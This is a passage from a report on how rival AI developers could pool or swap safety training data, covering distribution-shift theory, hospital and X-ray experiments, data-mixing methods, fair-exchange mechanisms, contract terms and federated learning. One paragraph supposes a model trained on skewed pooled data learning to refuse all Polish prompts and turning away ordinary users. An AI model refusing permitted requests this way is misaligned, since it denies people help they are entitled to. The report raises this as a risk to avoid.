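The calculations so far assume that a case from B is as useful to A as one of A's own. It may be less useful even within a category, for example if B's Polish cases come from schoolchildren with homework questions and A's Polish users are programmers.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out a limit on the harm from such differences. They considered a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers, as a misuse classifier does. It learns from m labelled cases, of which a fraction β comes from the recipient's own situations and the rest from outside. The recipient gives a weight of α to errors on its own cases and 1 − α to errors on the outside cases. With high probability, the trained classifier's error rate in the recipient's situations is no higher than:

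lowest achievable error + K × √( α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β) ) + 2(1 − α) × D

The term with K accounts for the risk that the classifier learns chance patterns in the sample. K is roughly proportional to √(d/m), where d is the classifier's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility, so K shrinks as the number of cases, m, grows. The square root next to K is smallest when α equals β, which gives every case equal weight regardless of its source. Considering this term alone, the recipient should use all the data it can get.

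The term with D, by contrast, grows with the weight on outside cases, and collecting more of those cases does not eliminate it. D is the distance between the recipient's situations and the outside ones. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, it consists of the difference between the two sets of prompts and λ, the combined error of the best single classifier for both sets. λ will be large if the developers label similar prompts in opposite ways.

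A can estimate the difference between the prompts without labels by mixing prompts from both developers and training a classifier to predict which developer each prompt came from. The estimated difference is zero if the classifier does no better than chance, and reaches its maximum of 2 if the classifier is always right. The comparison should stay within one category, such as Polish coding questions. Otherwise the classifier could succeed just by distinguishing Polish from English, and A wants data that differs in that way.

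A recipient can therefore have too much data of its own to benefit from outside data. Once it has more than about d/D² cases, the bound is lowest when it ignores the outside data, even if the supply is infinite. In an illustration with d = 1,601 and D = 0.715, this threshold was about 3,130 cases. Below the threshold, outside data can help, but a small batch may still not be worth using.

Ben-David and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews by training a classifier to tell positive from negative clothing reviews, partly using reviews of other products such as books and DVDs. Reviews of less similar products led to more errors, and the weights that minimised the bound also gave low error in practice, but the bound was much too loose to predict the error rate. The threshold doesn't transfer to language models, because d for a network with billions of parameters is so large that no safety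 dataset would come near it. The trade-off probably does transfer, so the more relevant data a developer already has, the more closely outside data must match its needs to be worth adding.

The paper's extension to several sources is more encouraging for pooled data. One version of the bound depends on the distance between the target and the weighted mixture of all the sources, and a mixture can be closer to the target than any single source. For example, A's mostly English dataset and B's mostly non-English one might match a multilingual target better together than either does alone.

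### Experiments in which added data helped or hurt

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, tested the trade-off on intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,500 cases to predict which patients would die, then added another hospital's cases to see whether predictions improved for 400 test patients at the original hospital. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. Guessing would score 0.5. The effect depended on which hospitals were paired. Adding hospital 443's records raised AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

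The researchers then looked for a way to predict which hospitals' data would help. Differences in patients' age, sex and race, or in death rates, had no significant relationship with how well a model from one hospital worked at another. But the more easily a classifier could tell which of two hospitals a record came from, the worse a model trained at one worked at the other. The correlation was only −0.30, which explains about a tenth of the variation, but it was enough to guide which hospitals to take data from. At hospital 199, AUC was 0.842 with the hospital's own data. It rose to 0.855 with data from the three most similar hospitals and fell to 0.826 with data from the three least similar. A mixture from all the hospitals left it at 0.842.

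Those results came from a simple statistical model. Adding data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved a neural network's performance at hospital 443, which fits the common belief that such networks benefit more from additional data. Language models may therefore be less vulnerable to this problem than simpler models.

The averages did not show large changes for particular groups of patients. When hospital 199 added data from the three most similar hospitals, accuracy for its worst-served group fell from 75% to 50%, even though AUC improved. The same strategy at hospital 443 raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 58% to 83%. The groups were small, so much of this may be chance. Still, a developer that adds outside data to help a neglected group has to measure the results for that group, because the average can move in the opposite direction.

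In the hospital records, the harm came from adding data unlike the recipient's. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found harm even when the added data came from a hospital where the model would be tested. The researchers used four collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels. For each label, they trained one model on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second one, then tested both models on images from both collections. They divided the test images into four groups (patients with and without the condition in each collection) and recorded each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst. Adding the second collection lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%. The share rose to 51% when the researchers kept the total number of images constant.

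They think the models learned to recognise the hospital. About 6.8% of the images in one collection showed pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in another, so a model trained on both can improve its guesses by working out where an image came from. It will then tend to miss pneumonia at the hospital where the disease is rarer. The source of an X-ray is very easy to recognise, since a network could pick the right collection out of four 73% of the time from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom this shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others, which is strong evidence that the models used it.

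Compton and colleagues also tried balancing the two collections by removing images from one, usually of patients without the disease, until both had the same proportion of sick patients. In the 47 cases where combining the data had been harmful, balancing improved on the unbalanced combination in 45, but beat training on a single collection in only 33. In the 61 cases where combining the data had already helped, balancing made results worse in 26, probably because it discarded images.

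Pooling A's and B's data could create the same kind of shortcut. Suppose most of B's Polish cases are harmful prompts with refusals, while half of A's English cases are harmless prompts with helpful answers. A model trained on the pool could learn to refuse whenever it sees Polish. It would do well on a test of harmful Polish prompts but turn away Polish speakers with ordinary questions. A should also ask B for harmless Polish prompts, in about the same proportion as in its own English data.

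### Whose answers to train on

Language models can also detect whose answers they are being trained on. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of answers to 10,000 safety prompts, with one answer in each pair marked as better. They varied where the answers came from and then sent each model 100 harmful requests. The table shows, for three of the models, the share of requests that GPT-4o judged to have produced a fully harmful answer.

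| Source of the answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, best against worst | 16% | 3% | 29% |
| Best against worst from a pool of 11 models | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| GPT-4o's answer against the model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% |

Each of the six models became safest when trained on its own answers, although a stronger model's answers might seem better to learn from. The researchers think models trained with GPT-4o's answers learned to imitate its style instead of its caution, because a very simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the small model's own almost perfectly. They couldn't identify the feature responsible. In a similar setup with preferred answers from an existing dataset, controlling for length, formatting and relevance hardly helped.

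The advantage of a model's own answers over the pool of 11 models is less certain. With 100 requests per model, a result of 3% rather than 5% means little. On a cruder measure that searches answers for keywords, the pool did better than the model's own answers for five of the six models and equally well for the other. The poor results from pairing GPT-4o's answers with the model's own are harder to dismiss. They appeared in all six models, and in most of them on both measures. The margins were wide on GPT-4o's scoring.

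If the finding holds for larger models, A might do better to import B's prompts without the answers. A's own model could write several answers to each Polish prompt, and a judge could pick the best and worst. This would also avoid the contractual problem of training on answers that a third company's model wrote. But A would need a judge that is reliable in Polish, which a developer short of Polish data may not have.

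### Choosing the proportions

A also has to decide how much of its training mix should come from B. Language-model developers make a similar decision when they combine web pages, code and books, usually by experimenting on small models, known as proxies. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes one such method, RegMix. The developer trains a small model on each of many random mixtures, fits a formula that predicts performance from the proportions, uses it to score many untried mixtures, and trains the large model on the highest-scoring one. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey of the field, also covers DoReMi, which adjusts the proportions while a small model is training, to improve the kinds of text on which it does worst.

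Some methods compare mixtures without trial training. *Domain2Vec* (2025) represents each dataset as a list of numbers and picks the mixture whose numbers are closest to those of a validation set, a sample of what the model should be good at. Whoever assembles the validation set therefore chooses, in effect, the target distribution.

A new partner's data would change the list of datasets to be mixed, but A wouldn't have to recalculate the whole mixture. *Olmix* (2026) tested a procedure that keeps the existing proportions for unaffected datasets and recalculates only the rest. Over five successive changes to the list, the procedure worked as well as recalculating everything and used 74% less computing. It also beat training without a chosen mixture by 11.6% on downstream tasks.

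However, tests on small models can give the wrong answer. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 ways of preparing training text, first with small models and then with larger ones that they had tuned separately for each dataset. When they trained the small models at the usual learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, the correlation between the rankings was below 0.75. A slight change in the rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better. With much lower rates, the correlation rose above 0.92. This fix is easy to apply, but the largest models in the experiment had only 1 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have.

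The best mixture may also depend on model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that the ideal share of knowledge-rich text grew with model size, while the shares of mathematics and code shrank. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) points out that very small experiments tend to be inaccurate for hard tasks such as mathematics and coding, because the models haven't trained enough. Safety cases that involve tools probably have the same problem, since a model that can't use tools can't show whether such cases help.

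These methods deal with pretraining text, and they assume the developer already has the data. Safety datasets are far smaller, so A could often run its experiments on the model it plans to release, or on a closely related one.

### A small trial before committing

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a way of testing one dataset at a time that takes little compute. The developers mix 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from the candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of ordinary web text, and briefly train an existing model on the result. They train a second copy on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, so they can tell whether an improvement came from the new dataset or just from more training. They add the datasets that do well to a full mixture of 100 billion tokens, which they test again before and after fine-tuning.

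A single trial shows a dataset's value at only one size. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) repeats the training at six lengths, from 2.1 billion to 75 billion tokens, and extrapolates from the trend.

A and B could adapt this design to their safety cases. B would tell A how many cases it has in each category and hand over 500 non-English cases. A or a third party should draw these at random, since B might otherwise send its best. A would then train three versions of the same model.

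| Version | English cases | A's non-English cases | B's non-English cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9,000 | 500 | 0 |
| More of A's own data | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| B's sample | 9,000 | 500 | 500 |

A can use the comparison to estimate how much B's cases are worth relative to its own. If B's 500 cases improve on the baseline by half as much as 500 of A's own, A can count each case from B as roughly half a case. Receiving 1,000 non-English cases from B would then raise A's effective sample size to about 5,140, rather than the 6,545 calculated earlier. If B's sample makes the model worse, A has learned this from only 500 cases. A could also add a fourth version with 500 cases that it has translated or generated itself, to see whether B's data improve the model more than data A can make alone.

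A should train each version several times, with different random seeds and learning rates. The test prompts should include both harmful and harmless requests, come from both developers, and not appear in either one's training data. A should decide in advance how large an improvement would justify the exchange and how large a decline in any category would rule it out.

The test set may need to be larger than the sample of training cases. A would need roughly 1,900 test prompts per category for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 6% to 4%. It would need somewhat fewer if it gave every version the same prompts. With 100 prompts, it could detect only a very large change.

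B would want to run the same trial on A's English cases, though it has less to gain. If those cases were as good as B's own, adding 1,000 of them would raise B's effective sample size from 9,600 to about 10,900. That is about 1,300 more, compared with a gain of about 2,900 for A from 1,000 of B's non-English cases.

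## Setting the terms of a pool or a swap between competitors

A and B may both benefit from exchanging cases but disagree about the terms. A has more to gain from an equal swap than B, and A's improved model may win customers from B. The terms also affect how much data each developer collects later. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several rules for such exchanges, but the evidence for them comes from proofs and simulations, not deals between real companies.

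### Why an open pool discourages collection

A pool that gives every member everything in it encourages free-riding, which means drawing on others' data while collecting or contributing little. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) calculated how severe free-riding could become. In their model, all members want to solve the same problem, all cases are equally useful, and each member pays a fixed cost for every case it collects. A member working alone stops collecting when the next case would cost more than the improvement is worth.

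Suppose that, working alone, developer C would collect 2,000 cases and developer D, whose costs are lower, would collect 3,000. If they pool everything, D still collects 3,000. That is more than C would have paid to collect, so C collects none, and the pool is no larger than D's own dataset. Adding members doesn't help, because only the one with the lowest costs collects anything. If some kind of case is too expensive for any member to collect alone, nobody collects it for the pool either.

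Real developers would probably not go this far. They gather some cases as a by-product of serving users, and a first exchange could draw on data they already have. The risk is greater in later rounds, because labelling Latvian prompts costs money and a developer that expects to get them from the pool next year has a reason to wait.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose that a central server train the models and give each member one whose quality depends on how much data that member contributes. A member that contributes no more than it would have collected alone gets a model trained only on its own data. Beyond that, each further case earns an improvement worth slightly more than the cost of collecting the case, until the member qualifies for a model trained on the whole pool. Every member then contributes enough to qualify, so the server never has to hand out a worse model. With the learning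 curve that the paper uses for its calculations, and many members with equal costs, each member collects up to three times as much data as it would alone.

The members gain nothing from this, because the extra collection uses up the whole benefit of cooperating. The benefit goes to the people who use the better models. That may suit a government that wants carmakers to share driving data, the paper's example, but a company has little reason to join a pool that leaves it no better off. The server also needs each member's cost of collecting a case. Without those figures, it must accept less extra data to get members to reveal them.

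### Trading one for one

Existing data consortia typically give larger contributors more access, according to *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025). Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, analyse a simple version of this principle that needs neither payments nor a central model. Each pair of participants exchanges the smaller of their two amounts. If participant i collects x_i cases, its total is:

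t_i = x_i + Σ min(x_i, x_j)

The sum runs over all the other participants j. For three developers that collect 5, 3 and 1 units of data, the rule gives these totals:

| Collected | Received from the others | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 + 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 + 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 + 1 | 3 |

In an open pool, all three developers would have 9 units. Under fair exchange, the developer with 1 unit would gain 3 by collecting one more, because both partners match it. The developer with 3 units would gain 2 by collecting another, and the developer with 5 would gain only the unit it collected. So the rule gives the developer that has contributed least the strongest incentive to collect more.

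For C and D, it works much better than an open pool. If the value of data grows with the logarithm of the amount, each can collect 2,000 cases and end up with 4,000. Compared with working alone, C gets twice as much data for the same work, and D gets a third more data for a third less work.

That outcome is stable, meaning that neither developer would gain by changing its own amount. An outcome where C and D have 1,500 cases each is also stable, since neither gains by going higher unless the other does too. Hakim and colleagues prove that one stable outcome is always best for everyone. When the others have more data, more partners match each case a developer collects, so it can collect less to reach a given total. Increases in the participants' totals therefore reinforce one another up to a highest stable level, where everyone has at least as much data, and is at least as well off, as in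 any other stable outcome.

An organiser can find this level by asking how many cases each participant would contribute if all the others matched it. The organiser fixes the total of the participant that would stop first, then repeats the question with the rest until everyone has an amount. No other set of amounts, stable or not, would make one participant better off without making another worse off.

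To do this, the organiser has to know what data cost each participant and what they are worth to it, but participants may lie. A truthful mechanism is a rule of exchange under which nobody gains by misreporting its data or costs. Fair exchange is truthful if the others report honestly and the organiser can enforce the result. The organiser could compel everyone to supply exactly the calculated amount, but it is enough to give nothing to a participant that delivers less than its amount and no credit for the surplus to one that delivers more.

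Without enforcement, a developer can gain by lying about how much data it wants. Suppose one developer wants 20 units in total and its partner wants 10. If both are honest, the developer collects 15 units, the partner collects 5, and they exchange 5. But if the developer claims to want nothing, its partner expects no exchange and collects all 10 units itself. The developer then collects 10 units instead of 15, exchanges them one for one, and ends up with 20. Under the weaker form of enforcement, the lie would fail because the developer's agreed amount would be zero.

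The guarantees also weaken if some participants refuse to deal with each other or the law forbids it. An organiser can still calculate a stable outcome, but there may no longer be one that everyone prefers. A developer may even end up worse off when a company it doesn't trade with collects more data, because a partner they share may then collect less.

### When the partners are also rivals

Fair exchange accounts for the cost of collecting data but not for the damage that a better-equipped competitor can do. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) adds this damage to a standard economic model of two companies. The similarity of their products, γ, is 0 if the products are unrelated and close to 1 if they are nearly identical. More data lowers a company's costs or, equivalently in the model, improves its product. The companies exchange all their data only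 if both expect higher profits.

Companies always gain from sharing data if their products don't compete. If the products do compete, a company gains only if its partner holds a large enough share of their combined data. The required share rises as the products become more similar, and it is higher if the companies compete by setting prices than by choosing how much to sell. It falls if the learning task is harder, because additional data remain useful for longer.

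A calculation shows how much the partner's size matters. Suppose the companies compete by choosing how much to sell, and the part of their costs that data can reduce shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. A company with n_i cases then gains from a full exchange with a rival that has n_j if:

(2 − γ) × (1/√n_i − 1/√(n_i + n_j)) > γ × (1/√n_j − 1/√n_i)

The left side reflects the company's own improvement, and the right side reflects the lead it gives up over its rival. If the larger company has 4,000 cases and its rival has 1,000, the larger company gains only if γ is below about 0.19. If they have 3,000 and 2,000, it gains however similar the products are.

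Unequal companies can still agree on a partial exchange. Tsoy and Konstantinov use a standard bargaining model in which the smaller company shares all its data and the larger one shares only a fraction. If γ is 0.8 and data affect only a small part of the companies' costs, a company with 4,000 cases would give about 170 of them for its rival's 1,000. In simulations with three and four companies, the groups that agreed to share were smaller on average when products were more similar or the task was easier.

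Frontier developers sell fairly similar assistants, so on this model they should be willing to pool all their data only with competitors that have comparable amounts. Safety data might be an exception, because customers may seldom choose an assistant for the quality of its refusals, and one developer's scandal may damage the others' business too. If so, helping a rival would hurt a developer less than the model implies.

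### Giving every company the same gain

Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, look for terms that leave the balance between rivals unchanged. A firm's precision, P(N), is the probability that a customer accepts what its model offers once the model has trained on N cases. Customers are more likely to visit firms with higher precision, and a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its precision.

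Pooling all their data gives the firms the highest combined profit, but a firm with a large dataset may end up worse off. The firms can share less, but Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that as long as no firm has received all the data, some other contract would make every firm better off. Once any one firm has all the data, no change can help one firm without hurting another.

Their equal-gain contract gives the firm with the most data everyone else's cases. Every other firm receives just enough to raise its precision by the same percentage. If n_i is a firm's own holding, n_max the largest holding and n_total the sum of all holdings, its final amount N_i satisfies:

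P(N_i) = P(n_i) × P(n_total) / P(n_max)

For example, let P(N) = N / (N + 1,000), and let two firms hold 4,000 and 1,000 cases. The larger firm receives all 1,000 of the smaller firm's cases, and its precision rises from 80% to 83.3%, a relative gain of about 4.2%. The smaller firm's precision has to rise by the same proportion, from 50% to about 52.1%, which takes 1,087 cases, so it receives only 87 of the larger firm's cases.

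The table compares this with other terms, assuming that the two firms are the only ones in the market and that customers divide between them in proportion to precision.

| Terms | Larger firm's cases | Smaller firm's cases | Larger firm's profit | Smaller firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gain | 5,000 | 1,087 | +4.2% | +4.2% |
| One for one | 5,000 | 2,000 | −6% | +54% |
| Full pool | 5,000 | 5,000 | −15% | +117% |

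The larger firm ends up with the same 5,000 cases each time, so its result depends entirely on how much its rival receives. A one-for-one trade, which looks fair when the partners don't compete, would lower the larger firm's profit. Equal gain protects the larger firm, but the smaller firm would give 1,000 cases and receive 87, and may well find those terms insulting. The smaller firm would also remain as far behind as before, which might give competition authorities a reason to object.

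Rivals are especially tempted to hide data, because a firm that declares only part of its dataset keeps the rest for itself while its competitors receive less. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that a firm never benefits from doing this under the equal-gain contract if additional data bring diminishing returns. In the example, if the smaller firm declared only 500 of its 1,000 cases, it would receive 17 cases instead of 87 and lose its entire gain. If the larger firm declared 2,000 cases instead of 4,000, its rival's cases would appear more valuable to it than they really are, and the rival would receive about 286 cases in return.

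The proof doesn't cover firms that exaggerate. In the paper's setup, firms send what they declare to a trusted central pool, so they can't declare cases they don't have. They could still pad their contribution with fabricated cases, which the pool would have to detect.

To estimate realistic gains, Colin-Mourre and colleagues used booking records from the travel site Expedia. They trained models on samples of different sizes to predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer had booked, and used the results as the precision curve. They then divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary firms and calculated each firm's profit under the contract. Profits rose by 8% to 68%, with the largest gains when the prediction task was hard and the firms had similar amounts of data. The measured curve didn't show diminishing returns everywhere, so a firm could gain by hiding data, but by at most 0.04%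 if it acted alone and 1.4% if two firms hid data at once.

The imaginary firms had the same kind of data because all the records came from one company's customers, but real competitors might have different kinds. The precision curve would also be expensive to obtain for a large language model, since someone would have to train many models on datasets of different sizes.

### Paying for difference instead of quantity

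Hakim and colleagues, Tsoy and Konstantinov, and Colin-Mourre and colleagues all assume in their main results that the participants' data come from one distribution. Under that assumption, the data differ only in quantity, and everyone wants more of the same. But developers that want to correct skew in their data are looking for data unlike their own.

A and B show that a count of cases can be badly misleading. Each holds 10,000 cases, so they would swap everything under either fair exchange or the equal-gain contract. But the full pool raises A's effective sample size far more than B's. If precision follows the same curve as before, with effective sample size in place of the number of cases, A's profit rises by 31% and B's falls by 2.4%, so B would be right to refuse the swap.

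In *On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies*, Akrami, Garg and colleagues (2024) propose that each participant should benefit from the data it receives about as much as its own data benefit the others. Participants can have different tasks. With more than two participants, credit for an improvement must be divided among several contributors. One method is the Shapley share, which is the average improvement from adding a contributor's data, taken over every order in which the contributions could have arrived. The exchange should also be stable, so that no group of participants could all do better by trading only among themselves. They prove that an exchange with both properties always exists if a participant's benefit changes smoothly with the data it receives and more data never make it worse off.

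The two ideas of fairness require A and B to exchange very different amounts of data. Under both, B receives all of A's cases. If usefulness means the increase in effective sample size, A should get about 5,300 randomly chosen cases from B, which gives each developer the equivalent of 8,600 additional balanced cases. If they adapt the equal-gain contract instead, A gets only about 485, which raises each developer's precision by 4.7%. The amounts differ mostly because A starts so far behind that a few hundred cases improve its precision as much as 10,000 improve B's. The proofs for the equal-gain contract don't extend to this adaptation, but the comparison shows that the developers have to agree on what counts as an equal benefit before they can set the amounts.

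Akrami and colleagues also assume a trusted server that can measure how much any bundle of data would help each participant. For language models, this measurement requires many training runs. Their other assumption, that more data never hurts, conflicts with the hospital experiments in which an added dataset made predictions worse. The developers could run a small trial to identify harmful batches and leave them out of the exchange.

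Finding the balanced exchange can be hard even if all the benefits are known. *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange* (Akrami and Chaudhury, 2026) gives an efficient method for datasets that overlap, where each makes the others less valuable. It also shows that the problem probably has no efficient solution in general if datasets complement each other. Data that correct opposite skews can be complementary, since having more English cases makes additional Polish ones more valuable to a developer that needs both. But the difficulty grows with the number of participants, so for half a dozen developers it would probably matter less than the cost of measuring the benefits.

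### Making contributors collect what is missing

A balanced exchange of existing data gives no one a reason to collect the kinds of cases that the pool lacks. *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* (Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2023) analyzes a setting in which each participant chooses which kinds of data to collect and how much. Each has access to certain kinds, such as data on patients from its own country, and cares only about how well the model works for those.

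Free-riding persists in this setting, and diverse data can cause it. If one participant's data are varied enough to cover everything a second participant cares about, the second contributes nothing. A developer with users in forty languages, for example, could end up supplying data to a competitor that operates in five of them.

The remedy resembles accuracy shaping, but with a separate quota for each kind of data. The organiser first calculates the contributions that would put the most information into the pool while leaving every participant at least as well off as it would be alone. It then publishes these quotas. A participant that misses any of them gets a model trained on only part of the pool, and that part is:

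share of the pool = exp( −(c/r) × total shortfall )

Here c is the participant's cost per case and r is roughly the number of independent kinds of data that matter to it. The organiser adds up the shortfalls across all kinds and ignores any surplus. Suppose a developer has to deliver 800 Polish cases and 200 Latvian ones, but delivers 1,000 Polish cases and no Latvian ones because Polish cases are easier to find. It would meet a rule that counted only the total, but under this rule it has a shortfall of 200. If c is 0.002 and r is 2, the developer receives a model trained on about 82% of the pool.

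For each case a participant leaves out, the penalty is the loss of information worth exactly as much as the case would have cost. The participant also loses whatever its model would have learned from that case. Huang and colleagues prove that every participant's best response is to fill its quotas, so again nobody receives a weaker model.

This is the closest of these proposals to what A and B need, but it defines information as how precisely the pooled data determine all the unknown quantities in a linear model at once. If the kinds of data have nothing in common, that measure favours equal numbers of each. Developers that have a different target distribution, or that care most about the worst-served language, would need another measure, and the proof might not apply to it. The organiser also has to know in advance what each participant can collect and at what cost. The paper's only test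 is a simulation with two participants and three kinds of data. Quotas also cannot fill gaps in areas that no participant can access.

Payments could replace some of these rules. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, study participants for whom it matters who supplies each case. They find that without coordination there may be no stable outcome, and that even the best stable outcome can cost far more than cooperation would. They propose calculating an inexpensive set of contributions and paying each participant exactly what its cases cost to collect, which removes any reason to lie. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) also treats payments as the way to get participants to contribute more than they otherwise would. For A and B, payment would be simpler than an uneven swap. A could buy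 the 1,000 non-English cases it wants, and B wouldn't have to accept thousands of English cases it hardly needs.

### What a written swap would have to settle

Frontier developers have not published a contract for swapping training data. Judging by the models and the legal limits, such a contract would probably need to cover the categories and amounts of data, the timing, the permitted uses and how a party can leave.

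The contract should define the categories first, because a promise of "1,000 non-English cases" would let B send 1,000 easy Polish ones. It should specify the language, the topic, whether the model has tools, and the proportion of harmful to harmless prompts. It should also state whether the cases include approved answers or only prompts, and which company's policy the labels follow. Each case needs a record of its origin that shows the giver has the right to share it. Near-copies of cases the recipient already has shouldn't count, since every rule based on quantity depends on the cases being new to the recipient.

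The developers should set a separate amount for each category, and a surplus in one should not offset a shortfall in another. A contract can easily include the enforcement rule from fair exchange, under which a developer that delivers less than its quota receives nothing for that category and one that delivers more receives nothing extra. The developers can set the exchange rate after a small trial, with a lower rate for cases that help the recipient less than its own cases do. The amounts also depend on consent because, as Tsoy and Konstantinov point out, a company can offer only the data of people who have agreed to the sharing.

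Neither developer can take a case back once the other has copied it, so if A delivers everything first, B can keep A's cases and send nothing. Swapping 1,000 cases in ten batches of 100 would limit A's loss to one batch. A neutral custodian could reduce the risk further by holding both developers' batches and releasing them together. The contract should also set deadlines for cases that lose value quickly. For example, a prompt that defeats a competitor's safeguards is most useful to that competitor before attackers find it.

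The permitted uses determine what the recipient can gain. A and B might allow each other to use the cases for safety training and to train misuse classifiers, but not to pass them to third parties or study them for clues about the other's products. They would also have to decide whether a recipient may write new cases modelled on the ones it received and include them in later exchanges. Test questions need a stricter rule, because training on them would make the recipient's scores meaningless. The developers might need narrower terms to rely on the proposed exemption from competition law.

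Exit is the hardest term to enforce. A developer that leaves can stop delivering cases and delete its copies of the other's, but its models keep what they have learned. The contract should state whether models already trained on the cases may stay in service, whether their successors may learn from them, and what happens if a competitor buys one of the parties. In a pool, several members might also leave together and continue without the rest. Akrami and colleagues' stability condition is meant to prevent this. They also note that participants could exchange gradients, the numerical corrections to a model computed from a batch of cases during training, instead of the cases themselves. A developer that left would then have none of the others' cases to pass on.

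## Exchanging the benefit of data without handing the data over

A contract that forbids a recipient to misuse a dataset can't undo a leak. If B's cases contain users' conversations or attacks that still work, B may prefer to keep them on its own servers and let A's model learn from them there. Ten drug companies have trained models together without showing one another their data, and researchers have assembled a language model from parts trained on separate datasets. But every such technique reveals something about the data, and a developer can't easily check its partner's cases without seeing them.

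### Federated learning

In federated learning, several parties train one model while each keeps its data on its own computers. A central server sends every party a copy of the model. Each party runs the copy on a batch of its own data, computes a gradient and returns it to the server. The server averages the gradients and uses the result to update the model. The cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

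A gradient can reveal a lot about the cases used to compute it. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, describe the platform the drug companies used. They report that someone who sees a single company's update can tell, with over 90% accuracy, whether a particular compound was in its training data. One defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single case noticeably changes the result, but this reduced accuracy more than the drug companies could accept.

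Secure aggregation lets a server add up several parties' gradients without seeing any party's actual gradient. Each pair of parties agrees on secret random numbers, which one party adds to its gradient and the other subtracts. The server receives only the scrambled gradients, but the random numbers cancel out when it adds them together.

Sharing only the total of the parties' gradients doesn't keep them private when there are just two parties, because each could subtract its own gradient from the total to get the other's. Larger groups have a similar problem when a party leaves, because the others can compare the model's updates before and after. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that contracts allow parties to join or leave only in groups. A party that leaves also can't remove what the shared model has already learned from its data.

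AI developers would face a more basic obstacle because federated learning requires everyone to train the same model, or at least the same part of one. Developer B can't compute a useful gradient for developer A's model without a copy of it, and A is unlikely to give its most valuable asset to a competitor. It would be easier to start with a shared misuse classifier, which is much smaller and isn't what either company sells.

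### Joint training by ten drug companies

The largest trial of federated learning between competitors is MELLODDY, a three-year European project with ten pharmaceutical companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis. The companies wanted to use a molecule's structure to predict how it would behave in laboratory tests, known as assays. Each company had decades of assay results that it treated as trade secrets. *MELLODDY* (2022), the paper on the project's findings, reports that the combined data held more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules in more than 40,000 assays.

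The companies divided the model into a trunk and heads. The trunk converts a molecule's structure into a list of numbers, and all ten companies trained it together through secure aggregation. A head converts those numbers into predictions for one company's own assays, and each company trained its head privately. No company had to reveal what it was testing for or agree with the others on how to test for it. The companies prepared their data with the same software and manual, and an outside firm audited the platform's security.

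A and B could build a misuse classifier with the same structure. They would jointly train a trunk that reads prompts in many languages, and each would train its own head to apply its policy, so they wouldn't have to agree on labels first.

All ten companies got better models than those they had trained on their own data. The typical gain was 4% at classifying molecules as active or inactive and 2% at estimating the strength of an effect. Oldenhof and colleagues measured these gains as a share of the distance between a company's own model and a perfect one, so the absolute improvements were smaller. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review, gives scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for the companies' own classification models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A 4% gain would raise a score of 0.7 to about 0.71.

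The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions also grew by about 10%. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a former student of the project's leader, points out that most of the additional confident predictions were about inactive molecules, but argues that even small gains are useful to a company that screens a million compounds. Gains were markedly larger for assays of toxicity and of how the body processes a drug. Adding more data continued to improve the models, but with diminishing returns.

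Computing for the third year's run cost $1.19 million, which is little for ten drug companies. But their networks were small, and the amount of data the parties must send grows with the number of parameters. The work also needed close coordination, because one company's mistake could force all the others to repeat steps.

MELLODDY compared joint training with training alone, so it doesn't show how much better models trained on fully pooled data would have been. In a much smaller toxicology study, *Federation of toxicological data resources for in silico New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*, federated models performed about as well as models trained on pooled data. Drug companies haven't always insisted on secrecy. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* describes an earlier collaboration, eTRANSAFE, in which companies shared drug-safety information from more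 than 10,000 studies. Competitors may be more willing to share safety data than the data behind their next product.

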